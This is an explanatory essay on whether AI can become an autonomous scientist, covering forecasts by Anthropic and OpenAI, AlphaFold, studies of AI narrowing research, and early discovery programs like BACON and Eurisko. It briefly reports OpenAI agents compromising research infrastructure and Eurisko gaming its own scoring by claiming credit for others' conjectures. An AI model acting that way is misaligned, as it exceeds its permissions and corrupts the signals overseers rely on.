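The argument begins with AI's steady improvement. Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document scaling laws, the observation that AI gets predictably better at cognitive tasks as developers add computing power and training. Amodei thinks public opinion swings between excitement and disappointment while AI improves smoothly. Clark adds that companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for future models, so some further progress is already assured.

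The most relevant trend for research is the growing length of the tasks that AI can finish. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In a passage that skybrian quotes in *Dario Amodei — The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei cites METR's estimate of about four hours for Claude Opus 4.5. According to OpenAI, AI could only do software tasks that take a person a few seconds a few years earlier.

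A rough calculation shows how someone might get from there to a date near 2030. Suppose a Nobel-level project would take one scientist three years, or about 6,000 working hours. Getting from 4 hours to 6,000 takes between ten and eleven doublings. Counting from January 2026, the date then depends on how fast the doublings come:

| Task length doubles every | AI reaches a three-year project |
|---|---|
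| 4 months | Mid-2029 |
| 7 months | Early 2032 |
| 12 months | Mid-2036 |

To get there by the end of 2030, the length would have to double about every five and a half months for five years. That does not seem absurd given the speed of recent progress, but the calculation assumes that a three-year project is simply a longer version of a four-hour task. Someone has already decided that the four-hour task is worth doing and how to score it. Warren looked for bacteria for two years without either advantage. (The 50% success rate is less of a problem than it sounds. Most ambitious research fails, so succeeding half the time would be superb, provided that somebody could tell which half.)

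The next step in the argument is that if AI can do AI research, each generation of models helps to build a better one, and the trend speeds up. Clark compares this to a 3D printer that can print a finer print head for itself. Amodei says the process has already started, because Claude writes much of Anthropic's code, and that AI may be only one or two years from building its successor autonomously. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from agents for every workday of human labour, and that the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day.

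This step assumes that speeding up part of the research speeds up all of it. If writing code takes half of a project and agents do it ten times as fast, the project finishes only 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double the speed. OpenAI similarly says that as agents take over more work, the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck, and computing power may become one too. It says that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a tiny share of what its agents write.

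The companies would also have to let the process run. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it later paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. It says it does not yet know how to safely reach fully self-improving AI. Pauses like this could delay the timetable, although perhaps not by much. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, the computing power used to train Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but researchers switched to other models and made up about 85% of the drop.

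Once a model is good enough, its developers can run many copies of it. Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" with, say, 50 million inhabitants, who could work on unrelated problems or collaborate. Clark describes a tiny version of this at Anthropic, in which one researcher set some initial directions for nine AI agents, which then did the research. According to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, Amodei argued in 2024 that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years, about ten times the normal rate. OpenAI's goal in *Using AI to Fast-Track Scientific Breakthroughs* is half that rate, or 25 years of science in five.

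The copies can help this much only if a lack of intelligence is what limits science and the copies think differently from one another. In 1979 a million copies of a model that gave too little weight to infection would all have gone on studying stomach acid. Developers could train groups of copies to differ, as Amodei suggests, but they would need to know which differences matter. He accepts that the physical world will limit the pace. AI for Less Suffering quotes a passage from his 2024 essay in which he recommends asking about "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much a little more intelligence achieves when everything else stays the same. Those returns would have been close to zero during the ulcer trial's seven years of follow-up.

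AI has improved fastest at mathematics and programming, and the forecasters expect the natural sciences to follow. *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now* (Buntz, 2026) describes a June 2026 event in San Francisco where Anthropic made this case. Zubair Jandali, who heads the company's sales effort in healthcare and life sciences, said that coding had "irreversibly changed" and that the scientific method is a loop, much like the loops in which programmers now run their agents. A marketing image at the event compared AI's progress in research with its earlier progress in coding.

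Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who writes about drug discovery, has answered this kind of reasoning before. In 2007 Andy Grove, the former head of the chip-maker Intel, complained that drug companies lacked the urgency of the semiconductor business. Lowe replied that medical research is different because nobody designed the human body, whereas engineers designed the chips and know how they work. He later named the mistake the "Andy Grove Fallacy". The same difference applies to coding agents, which work on software that programmers made.

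Amodei said at the event that he basically agrees with Lowe about biology, which he called a "super messy evolved system". But he thinks AI differs from earlier engineering tools because it can help make sense of the mess. This is the forecasters' strongest reply. A model that learned biology from enough data might not need anyone to have designed the cell, just as language models learned grammar without being given the rules. Amodei was not certain, and said he saw only "the beginnings" of AI as a general scientific collaborator. Lotte Bjerre Knudsen, who led research behind the drugs liraglutide and semaglutide at Novo Nordisk, expects AI to reduce the number of medicines that fail. She also thought people would have to listen to Lowe "probably for another 10 years".

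### Four startups and their plans

Several startups are betting on the same argument, but they disagree about how to get from computers to laboratories.

Sakana AI, in Tokyo, largely avoids the problem. Its system, The AI Scientist, automates machine learning research, where experiments are computer programs, so the company can run the whole cycle without a laboratory. But success in machine learning would be weak evidence that the same approach works on cells or metals. Sakana raised about $135 million in November 2025.

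Edison Scientific, which Rodriques and his colleagues spun out of FutureHouse in 2025, works mainly on biology and starts with what scientists have already published or measured. A user gives its system Kosmos a question and a dataset, and Kosmos reads papers and analyses the data for hours. This approach corresponds to the second of Rodriques's waves, and it makes sense if existing data contain many important findings that nobody has noticed, as in Zou's COVID-19 example. Edison raised $70 million in December 2025.

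Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs think AI will need a great deal of new data, and that they should own the laboratories that produce it. Lila, founded by the American investment firm Flagship Pioneering, is building automated laboratories for biology, chemistry and materials, and calls its goal "scientific superintelligence". It had raised about $550 million by October 2025. Periodic, whose founders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, concentrates on physics and chemistry, and one of its early aims is a superconductor that works at higher temperatures. It raised $300 million in its first funding round, in September 2025. Laboratory tests give a model something like the feedback it gets from running code, since a material either conducts without resistance or does not, but each test takes longer and costs more.

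The large AI companies are moving in the same direction. In April 2026 Anthropic paid roughly $400 million in stock for Coefficient Bio, an eight-person startup building AI tools to plan drug research. Anthropic has since begun its own search for drugs against neglected diseases. According to Buntz, the company presented this as a way to gain experience developing drugs and credibility with the drug companies it sells to. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has outlined how licensing and intellectual-property deals could give OpenAI a share of the value of discoveries made with its models.

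Nearly everyone in the first table therefore stands to gain if customers and investors believe that AI scientists are close. This is a good reason to check their claims, but it does not make them wrong. They see new models months before outsiders do, and a company that spends $400 million on eight people probably believes at least some of its own forecast. They also say things that do not help their business. Clark, for example, told his Oxford audience that slowing AI development would probably be a good thing if the world could coordinate it.

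### How the forecasts have done so far

OpenAI's forecast of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and Altman's similar forecast have both come true, but neither was very demanding. OpenAI published its forecast in 2025, and earlier that year Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had already found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. State of AI's *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?* calls this the first improvement in that setting since 1969. People had chosen the problem and written the program that scored the answers. Many more results of this sort followed in 2026, including OpenAI's own in mathematics. In *Import AI 480*, Clark gives the example of a startup called Physical Superintelligence, which turned a conjecture in quantum physics into a theorem. He thinks such results are quickly becoming unremarkable.

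OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had its research intern, on the schedule Pachocki had given eleven months before. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. MIT Technology Review had reported a similar definition in March, so OpenAI did not obviously lower the standard at the last moment.

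But OpenAI did the measuring itself, and used another AI agent to judge whether tasks had succeeded. Over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and the definition requires tasks that last a few days. The interventions suggest that the intern is a long way from the automated researcher of 2028, though they do not disqualify it as an intern, because human interns need help too. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 workdays of agent effort measure how much work OpenAI hands over to agents, not how many researchers it could replace.

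Anthropic's claim that Claude can "run the work" of life-science research is partly true. The product it launched that day, Claude Science, connects Claude to more than 60 databases and other resources. One agent divides the work among specialist agents, and another checks citations and calculations. This could take over much of the analysis, which is where Jandali said the loop stalls. Claude Science does not perform the experiment, which Jandali said still "happens at the bench". In January, an Anthropic colleague had advised customers not to let Claude write clinical trials or communicate with the US drug regulator without their involvement. In February, another colleague, Jonah Cool, described scientists who had a hundred possible experiments and money for ten, and wanted help choosing. Such help is useful, but it is much closer to Level 2 on King's scale than to an AI scientist.

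Clark forecast that in November 2026 AI would be good enough at biology to be "highly relevant" to advancing science. Supporters of the forecast could cite the laboratories already using Claude, or Anthropic's disputed claim that Claude helped to discover an enzyme system. But Clark didn't say how to measure relevance, so the forecast is hard to disprove.

Anthropic forecast that by early 2027, now a few months away, powerful AI would outdo Nobel laureates in most disciplines, including biology. Current models can already use a computer and work for hours on their own, and in mathematics and programming the comparison with laureates no longer seems far-fetched. But in June 2026 Amodei spoke cautiously of the beginnings of a scientific collaborator, which is hard to reconcile with AI surpassing laureates in biology by early 2027.

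State of AI, an annual report on the industry, set the strictest test. In 2025 it predicted that within a year an AI agent would make a meaningful discovery from end to end. People could choose the broad field and provide access to equipment, but the agent had to come up with the central idea, direct the experiments and produce the paper. The best evidence would be independent scientists reproducing the result. Before the verdict was due in October 2026, State of AI assessed that no system had yet done all of this. Rodriques's forecast requires a system to meet this test by 2030 with a discovery that also ranks among the best in its field, unless he would accept a discovery for which people chose the question.

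## The view that AI will remain an instrument in human hands

Many scientists expect AI to change research enormously without ever becoming a scientist itself. They see it as an instrument, like a telescope, that people direct and that shows them things they could not otherwise see. That role would still be important, since much Nobel-winning science has depended on new instruments. Pushmeet Kohli, who heads science research at Google DeepMind, calls current AI "a tool nonetheless", but he also expects it to enable dozens of Nobel-level breakthroughs within five years (Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*). That is more than the 15 science prizes the committees will award in that time.

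### AlphaFold

The best example supporting this view is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. It won its developers a Nobel Prize, yet people made nearly all the decisions around it.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which determines what the protein does. In 1972 Christian Anfinsen won a Nobel Prize for finding that the sequence of amino acids fixes the shape. When he unfolded a protein, it folded back the same way. In principle, someone could work out the shape from the sequence alone, but a chain of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Biologists had been trying for more than forty years when DeepMind took up the problem. Kohli says the company looks for "root node" problems, bottlenecks whose solution would make many later discoveries possible. Protein folding also suited AI because it had a clear measure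 of success and plenty of data.

AlphaFold's developers used data from experimenters, available in a public archive called the Protein Data Bank. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) says that experimenters had determined the structures of around 100,000 different proteins, and that each took months or years. If the average was one year, the developers started with 100,000 years of other people's work.

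AlphaFold was also tested by outsiders, through CASP, a contest that John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded in 1994 and that takes place every two years. Experimenters who have just solved a protein's structure keep it secret until the contestants have submitted their predictions, so nobody can adjust a program to fit the answers. The main score is roughly the percentage of the protein chain that a program puts in the right place. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Computational Protein Design and Protein Structure Prediction* (2024), the best programs up to 2016 averaged below 40 on the hardest proteins. AlphaFold scored about 60 in 2018, and a redesigned version, AlphaFold2, scored about 90 in 2020, which is close to the accuracy of experiments. AlphaFold2's typical error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

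AlphaFold2 starts with a protein's sequence and the sequences of related proteins, mostly from other species. When two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one often requires a matching change in the other. The network estimates how every pair of amino acids is related and repeatedly checks these estimates against the sequences. It then calculates where the atoms go and feeds the result back in for another round. It also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is, so biologists know which parts to trust.

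People then decided what to do with AlphaFold's predictions, which now cover more than 200 million proteins. Kohli reports that over three million scientists have used them on problems from malaria to plastic pollution. *Where to From Here?* describes one group that combined AlphaFold with a similar program, RoseTTAFold, to study 8.3 million pairs of yeast proteins and found 106 previously unidentified assemblies.

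On King's scale of autonomy, AlphaFold is at about Level 1, because it decides only how to do one bounded task. AI with almost no autonomy has therefore already contributed to Nobel-winning work. Kohli's forecast could come true in the same way, dozens of times over, without anyone building an AI scientist.

### What the 2024 prizes rewarded

Half of the 2024 chemistry prize went to David Baker "for computational protein design". The other half went jointly to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper "for protein structure prediction", according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They cracked the code for proteins’ amazing structures* (2024). Baker works on the reverse of AlphaFold's problem, starting with a shape and looking for a sequence that will fold into it. His breakthrough came in 2003, when his group used a program called Rosetta to design a protein unlike any in nature. Rosetta assembled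 fragments of known proteins and searched for low-energy arrangements. That method did not use a neural network, so the prize was only partly for AI in today's sense.

The physics prize went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024) explains that Hopfield invented a network that stores patterns and can restore a damaged image to the closest one it has stored. Hinton built on this to make the Boltzmann machine, which learns the typical features of a kind of data from examples.

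The history of AlphaFold supports the instrument view, because people picked the problem, gathered the data and set the test. Supporters sometimes point out that all these laureates are people, but this is much weaker evidence, because the rules would not have let the committee choose AlphaFold.

### Whether a machine can discover anything

People who call AI an instrument disagree about why it will stay one. Some think a machine cannot be a discoverer even in principle. Others think only that present systems lack something a discoverer needs. Still others accept that autonomy is possible but think science will go better with people in charge.

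Roger Kornberg, who won the chemistry prize in 2006, comes closest to ruling out discovery by autonomous AI in principle. He told Kumar (2026), in *Nobel laureates in Dubai*, that "AI is limited by existing knowledge", whereas discovery often concerns something outside it. Taken literally, this is wrong. AlphaFold2 is often accurate for proteins that resemble no known structure. In 2019 Regina Barzilay's team at MIT used a neural network to find that an abandoned diabetes drug kills drug-resistant bacteria, which was not previously known.

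Kornberg could reply that people asked both of those questions, and that the greatest discoveries need a new question or concept. That is a better argument, but it no longer follows simply from the fact that AI learns from what people already know, because human scientists do too. Robin Warren had read the same textbooks as the colleagues who dismissed his stomach bacteria. But he also had a slide on which the bacteria appeared as a blue line, and a laboratory could show that slide to an AI.

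### What present systems may lack

Subbarao Kambhampati thinks AI is missing lived experience. He sees evidence for this in two models, described in Scientific American, that learned to give the right answers without learning what made them right. One could predict how a planet orbits its star but could not reproduce the laws of physics that govern the orbit. The other learned to navigate New York City but could not produce an accurate map of its streets.

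The examples show that good predictions can hide poor understanding, but not that experience is the cure, since people watched the planets for thousands of years before Newton explained the orbits. Experience probably matters more in some fields than others. A doctor who has spent time with ulcer patients may ask questions that a machine would never ask, but nobody can experience protein folding firsthand. Kambhampati's argument also does not rule out future AI scientists, because some researchers are already combining AI with robots to give it experience of the world.

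Duncan Haldane, a 2016 physics laureate, told Kumar that current language models basically repeat what is already known. That was an overstatement, because AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model, had found its new way of multiplying grids of numbers the year before. His other doubt is harder to answer. He said that the best discoveries are often accidents, and that it is "not at all clear" that AI can make such discoveries.

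A machine can produce as many accidental results as its owners will fund, but somebody has to notice the useful ones, as Hideki Shirakawa did with his botched film. AI agents still seem weak at this, since Kohli reports that they tend to find solutions that violate unstated assumptions unless scientists define the problem extremely precisely. For instance, an agent asked for something that kills the ulcer bacterium might suggest bleach if the researcher didn't specify that it must be safe for the patient. Such an agent may also need a person to tell it which accidents are worth investigating.

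### The case for partnership

Kohli thinks the scale of what scientists now study and the slowness of testing ideas have become obstacles to the scientific method. AI helps with both, while people decide what to ask and why the answer matters. Google's AI co-scientist, a team of agents that proposes hypotheses and experimental plans, works on goals that people set. Kohli expects scientists to become "architects of questions". But he also says the co-scientist's results suggest that AI will raise important questions before anyone thinks to ask them, so he seems to regard the present division of labour as temporary.

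The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that producing more science does not necessarily speed up progress, because the bottleneck may be elsewhere. Requarth's *AI won't fix a broken system* quotes an analysis that compares producing more science to adding lanes to a highway when a tollbooth is causing the delay. Materials science has such a bottleneck. DeepMind's program GNoME predicted 380,000 new stable materials, but someone still has to make them and measure their properties, which would take a laboratory about a thousand years at a rate of one material a day.

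This is a good reason to doubt that AI will speed up science as much as its developers hope. Whether it is also a reason to keep people in charge depends on what causes the delay. Delays from laboratory work or clinical trials will slow an AI scientist as much as a human one. But if the delay comes from people having to read, judge and approve everything, that is an argument for giving AI more autonomy.

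Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist at Yale, and Molly Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton, are more worried about what scientists would lose. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), they warn of a phase of science in which "we produce more but understand less". They argue that researchers like AI because it promises to make them more productive and objective, but that it can also give them the illusion that they understand more than they do. This illusion can then hide the growth of a "monoculture", as when one type of method or question crowds out the others.

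Suppose a model used patients' stomach acid, smoking and stress to predict very accurately who would develop ulcers. Doctors might feel that they finally understood the disease, and a pathologist who talked about bacteria would find it even harder to get them to listen. Crockett's answer is to have people with different standpoints do the research. In *Doing more but learning less* (2024), an announcement from Yale, she says that replacing them with AI tools would undo progress towards including more perspectives in science.

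Messeri also fears that AI is taking over the tasks that junior scientists learn from. Ardem Patapoutian, a 2021 laureate, told Kumar that graduate students used to spend five or six years solving a protein's structure, and AlphaFold now provides one within minutes. That saves much tedious work, but some of those students were also learning how to do research.

Messeri and Crockett's warning about illusions of understanding applies to AI instruments as well as to AI scientists. People who trust a tool too much can also think they understand more than they do, so keeping people in charge is not enough to prevent the illusion.

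### Evidence that AI narrows research

The largest study of this question is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model classified each paper by whether it had used AI, based on its title and abstract. Its classifications agreed well with those of human experts on a sample. It identified 310,957 papers that had used AI, or 0.75% of the total.

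To compare the range of topics, the researchers used another model to turn each paper into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew batches of papers and measured how far each batch spread. For a batch of n papers at positions p₁ to pₙ, with average position c, the "knowledge extent" is the distance from c to the farthest paper:

KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

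The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. A single odd paper can change this measure, but a second measure, based on how evenly papers were spread across topics, gave the same result. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues call these groups "lonely crowds", in which many people work around one popular result without building on each other's work.

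AI seemed to benefit individual scientists. Those who used it published about three times as many papers a year, received nearly five times as many citations and led their first project 1.37 years sooner. Teams that used AI had fewer junior members, an average of 1.99 compared with 2.89 for other teams, which fits Messeri's concern. But junior scientists who used AI were more likely than others to later lead projects.

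The study compares AI papers with other papers, and fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI, so the difference of nearly 5% does not mean that AI has shrunk science as a whole by that much. Science narrows only if scientists who take up AI abandon topics that nobody else then studies. Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish cause and effect, but they found that AI papers cluster where data are plentiful, which is also where AlphaFold succeeded.

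The study poses a problem for both sides. Most of the AI in it consisted of older tools for sorting data and recognising images, and people chose the topics, so the narrowing happened while AI was an instrument in human hands. James Evans's research group at Chicago, which took part in the study, partly blames incentives that lead scientists to optimise what they already know (University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*). An AI scientist would have no career to protect and might explore more widely, as Kitano hopes, unless thousands of laboratories ran copies of one model.

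### The reply from believers in autonomy

People who expect autonomous AI scientists can accept AlphaFold's history and reply that it describes a passing stage, because the human share of the work has shrunk repeatedly. In 1974 researchers predicted parts of a protein's structure from simple statistics on 15 known proteins. By 2018 AlphaFold could estimate the distances between amino acids, and a separate procedure turned them into a structure. Two years later, a single network handled the whole prediction. AI has since been applied to other stages of research. Systems such as Coscientist run experiments, and Google's co-scientist has proposed biomedical hypotheses that held up in laboratory tests, so people no longer have to come up with every hypothesis.

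The telescope comparison also fits these newer systems badly, because a telescope does not suggest what to look at next. Kohli himself expects future systems to propose hypotheses, design experiments and seek out their own data, with human oversight.

The trend is real, but it is a less reliable guide to the last stage, choosing the question. AI has advanced fastest where people could score its work quickly, as CASP did for protein structures. There was no such score for Warren's choice of question in 1979. The work left to people can also grow. Scientists who use agents now spend time spelling out assumptions that a human colleague would have taken for granted.

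### What would count against each view

The claim that machines cannot, even in principle, discover anything would fail if an AI system introduced an important new concept that specialists could not trace to its training data or to a hint from a person. More predictions like AlphaFold's would not refute it, because people would still have supplied the question.

Kambhampati would be wrong if models whose only access to the world is through data regularly produced new questions that proved fruitful. He would gain support if the questions became much better once the models could use robots. Laboratories could test Haldane's doubt fairly cheaply by planting a real but unexplained anomaly in the data for an unrelated task and seeing whether the agent stops to investigate it without being told that anomalies matter.

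Funders could test whether partnership works better by giving the same problems and budget to AI systems working alone and to scientists working with the same systems. If the scientists' interventions usually made the results worse, that would seriously weaken the practical case for partnership. Messeri and Crockett's argument would still partly hold, because they also value human understanding for its own sake. But their prediction would look doubtful if the fields that relied most on AI went on to study a wider range of questions and make fewer mistakes.

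The case for autonomy would weaken if AI kept improving at the tasks people gave it while people still chose the question behind every important discovery. The share of tasks on which OpenAI's research intern needs human help could provide an earlier sign. If the forecasts of autonomy are right, that share should fall quickly as the models improve, even as the tasks get longer.

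## What became of earlier predictions of machine discovery

Predictions like these are nearly as old as AI. On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and one would write music that critics took seriously. By then a computer would also "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", according to the text in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). Simon had worked out the talk's content with Allen Newell, as Simon and Newell (1958) explain in *Heuristic Problem Solving*.

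They had some grounds for optimism. Their program, the Logic Theory Machine, had proved 38 of the 52 theorems they gave it from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. One of its proofs was more elegant than the original. Wang (1960) then wrote programs that proved more than 200 theorems from the same book. But the first of these programs used a procedure guaranteed to determine whether a given statement in a simple branch of logic could be proved. The theorems were easier than they had looked, so proving them did not mean that machines were getting close to discovery.

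The mathematician Richard Bellman objected at once to Simon and Newell's forecast. His *Letter to the Editor* offers would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism", which is never to make negative predictions. In their own *Letter to the Editor*, Simon and Newell (1958) wrote that he had charged them with being incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. Fortune (1958) wrote more cautiously that a computer might "someday" discover and prove a new theorem. Unlike Simon and Newell's forecast, this prediction had no deadline, so it could never be proved wrong.

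Computers missed the deadline. In 2002, 35 years later, Colton wrote in *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics* that he could not find a theorem that mathematicians considered important and that a computer had both discovered and proved. Programs had usually done one or the other. Graffiti produced conjectures about networks of points and lines, and mathematicians wrote more than 60 papers about those conjectures. Another program produced the conjecture that every perfect number (a number such as 6 or 28 that equals the sum of its smaller divisors) has a prime number of 1s when written in binary, which Colton and his colleagues then proved. Other programs had both found and proved new results in geometry and algebra, but mathematicians had not so far considered these important.

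### The Robbins conjecture

The best candidate from the twentieth century is a proof from 1996 about Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false statements. If x + y means "x or y" and n(x) means "not x", three equations are enough to derive the whole subject, as E. V. Huntington showed in 1933. Soon afterwards Herbert Robbins suggested replacing the most complicated of the three with a simpler one:

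n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

The equation is true of statements, where it means that if "x or y" and "x or not y" both hold, x must hold. Robbins and Huntington could not show that this equation and Huntington's other two lead to all the rest of Boolean algebra, and neither could the logician Alfred Tarski and his students.

*Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) describes how a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture. In the early 1980s, Steve Winker had shown that it was enough to prove that there are always two elements C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C). William McCune, who wrote EQP at Argonne National Laboratory, had it assume that no such pair existed and derive consequences until it reached a contradiction, which took about eight days. He also restricted the search, and *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture* (Hurd, 2004) gives an example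 in which one restriction cut the number of ways to match two expressions from 1,044,569 to 139, at the risk of missing a proof. Another program, Otter, then produced a more detailed proof, and a simple program checked every step.

Hurd calls the proof of the Robbins conjecture the first checkable computer proof of a theorem that had defeated real mathematicians. But Robbins had supplied the statement, and Winker had reduced it to something a computer could search for. The theorem's importance is also doubtful. A 1996 mailing-list post, *breakthrough in AI*, puts the problem on the fringe between mathematics and logic.

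Half of the prediction therefore came true about thirty years late. IBM's Deep Blue fulfilled the chess forecast in 1997, also about thirty years late. AI systems have since proved many more theorems, mostly in answer to questions that people asked. If one of these systems both found an important statement and proved it, then Simon and Newell's full prediction came true nearly sixty years late.

### DENDRAL and BACON

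In 1965 Edward Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who already had a Nobel Prize, started work on DENDRAL, a program that helped chemists identify unknown molecules with a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules into charged fragments and weighs them. A chemist usually knows which atoms a molecule contains but not how they are connected. Twenty carbon atoms and 42 hydrogen atoms, for example, can form 366,319 different structures.

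DENDRAL first used a compound's spectrum to work out which groups of atoms had to be present and which could not be. It then listed every structure that met those conditions, predicted the spectrum each would produce and ranked them by how well they matched the real one. Its great advantage was that it overlooked nothing. Lenat recalls in *EURISKO* that chemists had published supposedly complete lists of the structures for various formulas, and that DENDRAL often found some they had missed. He classes DENDRAL's work as problem solving rather than discovery.

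DENDRAL's successor, Meta-DENDRAL, came closer to discovery. Chemists had to write DENDRAL's rules about which bonds break in a mass spectrometer, but Meta-DENDRAL worked out such rules from molecules whose structures and spectra were already known. It began with very general rules, such as that a certain type of bond breaks, and added details about the neighbouring atoms as long as the predictions improved. In 1976 its developers published new rules for several groups of steroids in a leading chemistry journal. This was probably the first time that a program had contributed new general knowledge to a natural science. People had chosen the steroids and defined the terms for atoms and bonds that the program used in its rules.

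BACON, which Pat Langley developed with Simon and others from the late 1970s, looked for laws in tables of numbers. It needed only a few simple rules to find Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun (D) to the time it takes to go round (P). If two quantities rise together, BACON divides one by the other. If one rises while the other falls, it multiplies them. If the result is constant, or nearly so, it reports a law. With distances in multiples of the Earth's distance and times in years, the calculation goes like this:

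| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.540 | 29.460 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so BACON computes D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies it by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies those two and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet.

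Kepler took more than twenty years to find this law. He did not start with this table, and nobody had told him that distance and time were the only two columns he needed. He also considered musical harmonies and nested geometrical solids as explanations for the planets' orbits. To test how much difference the table makes, Simon and Yulin Qin later gave the numbers to 14 people without saying what they were, and four of them found the law. BACON is good evidence that a machine can find a law once someone has chosen the right variables, but choosing them may have been the harder part of Kepler's work.

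### AM and Eurisko

Douglas Lenat wanted a program that would choose its own variables. His program AM, which appeared in 1976, started with about 100 basic ideas about sets and some 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb for deciding what to look at next. Lenat reported in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts in an hour, including the natural numbers and arithmetic.

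*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) explains how AM reached prime numbers. One heuristic was to create a new concept from the overlap between two concepts when some but not all examples of one were also examples of the other. AM found that some numbers have exactly two factors, as 7 has only 1 and 7, and so defined the primes. Another heuristic was to try an operation on an interesting special case. AM added primes, found that the sums covered the even numbers, and proposed that every even number is the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach had made essentially the same conjecture in 1742, and nobody has proved it.

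This was impressive for 1976, but other researchers disputed how much of it AM had done. Most of its other concepts were well known or useless. One checked whether two things were equal and put the answer, true or false, into a set. Lenat also supplied some of the meaning. To get from sets to numbers, AM replaced every item in a list with the same symbol, so that any list of three things became T, T, T. Lenat named these lists "Numbers". Haase argues that AM had only a special kind of list, and that Lenat made the connection with numbers.

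In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that the program's techniques were "somewhat obscure", however well it performed. The number of heuristics depended on how one counted them. Lenat (1982), answering similar criticism, said there were in one sense about 150 rather than 243, and that some of the 150 were very big. He said the supposed obscurities were central to how AM worked, because much of its power came from writing and testing tiny programs in the language Lisp.

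Each concept in AM was a short piece of Lisp code, and AM made new concepts by altering the code. Because Lisp is closely related to mathematics, a small change to a mathematical definition often produced another sensible definition. AM did its own searching, but Lisp made useful mathematics unusually easy to find. Lenat and Brown concluded in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that the choice of representation had played a crucial role in AM's success.

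AM eventually stopped producing good ideas, and Lenat thought it needed new heuristics for the new subjects it had reached. He built Eurisko to discover them. Discovering heuristics was much harder than he expected, because random changes to a heuristic's code usually produced nonsense. He had to design a new language in which small changes made sense.

Eurisko's greatest success was in Traveller, a game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Most entrants in the 1981 US tournament brought about 20 large ships, but Eurisko won with a fleet it had designed of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a different fleet.

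Lenat had entered 146 concepts for the game by hand, and after each night's run he removed heuristics he considered bad and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the victory and Eurisko 40%, but insisted that neither could have won alone. He also admitted that Eurisko had found loopholes rather than principles of naval warfare. For example, the first hit on a ship's crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit then left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

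Eurisko also found loopholes in its own scoring. Lenat discovered that one new heuristic had quickly earned almost the highest possible rating by adding its name to the list of discoverers whenever another part of the program made a valuable conjecture. In mathematics, Eurisko considered about a thousand concepts in 500 hours and rated 200 of them interesting, but it produced no powerful new heuristics for set theory or number theory. It did better in chip design, where it found a simple three-dimensional device that performed two logical operations at once. Lenat thought discovery programs would do best in fields people had barely explored.

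### Swanson's missing connections

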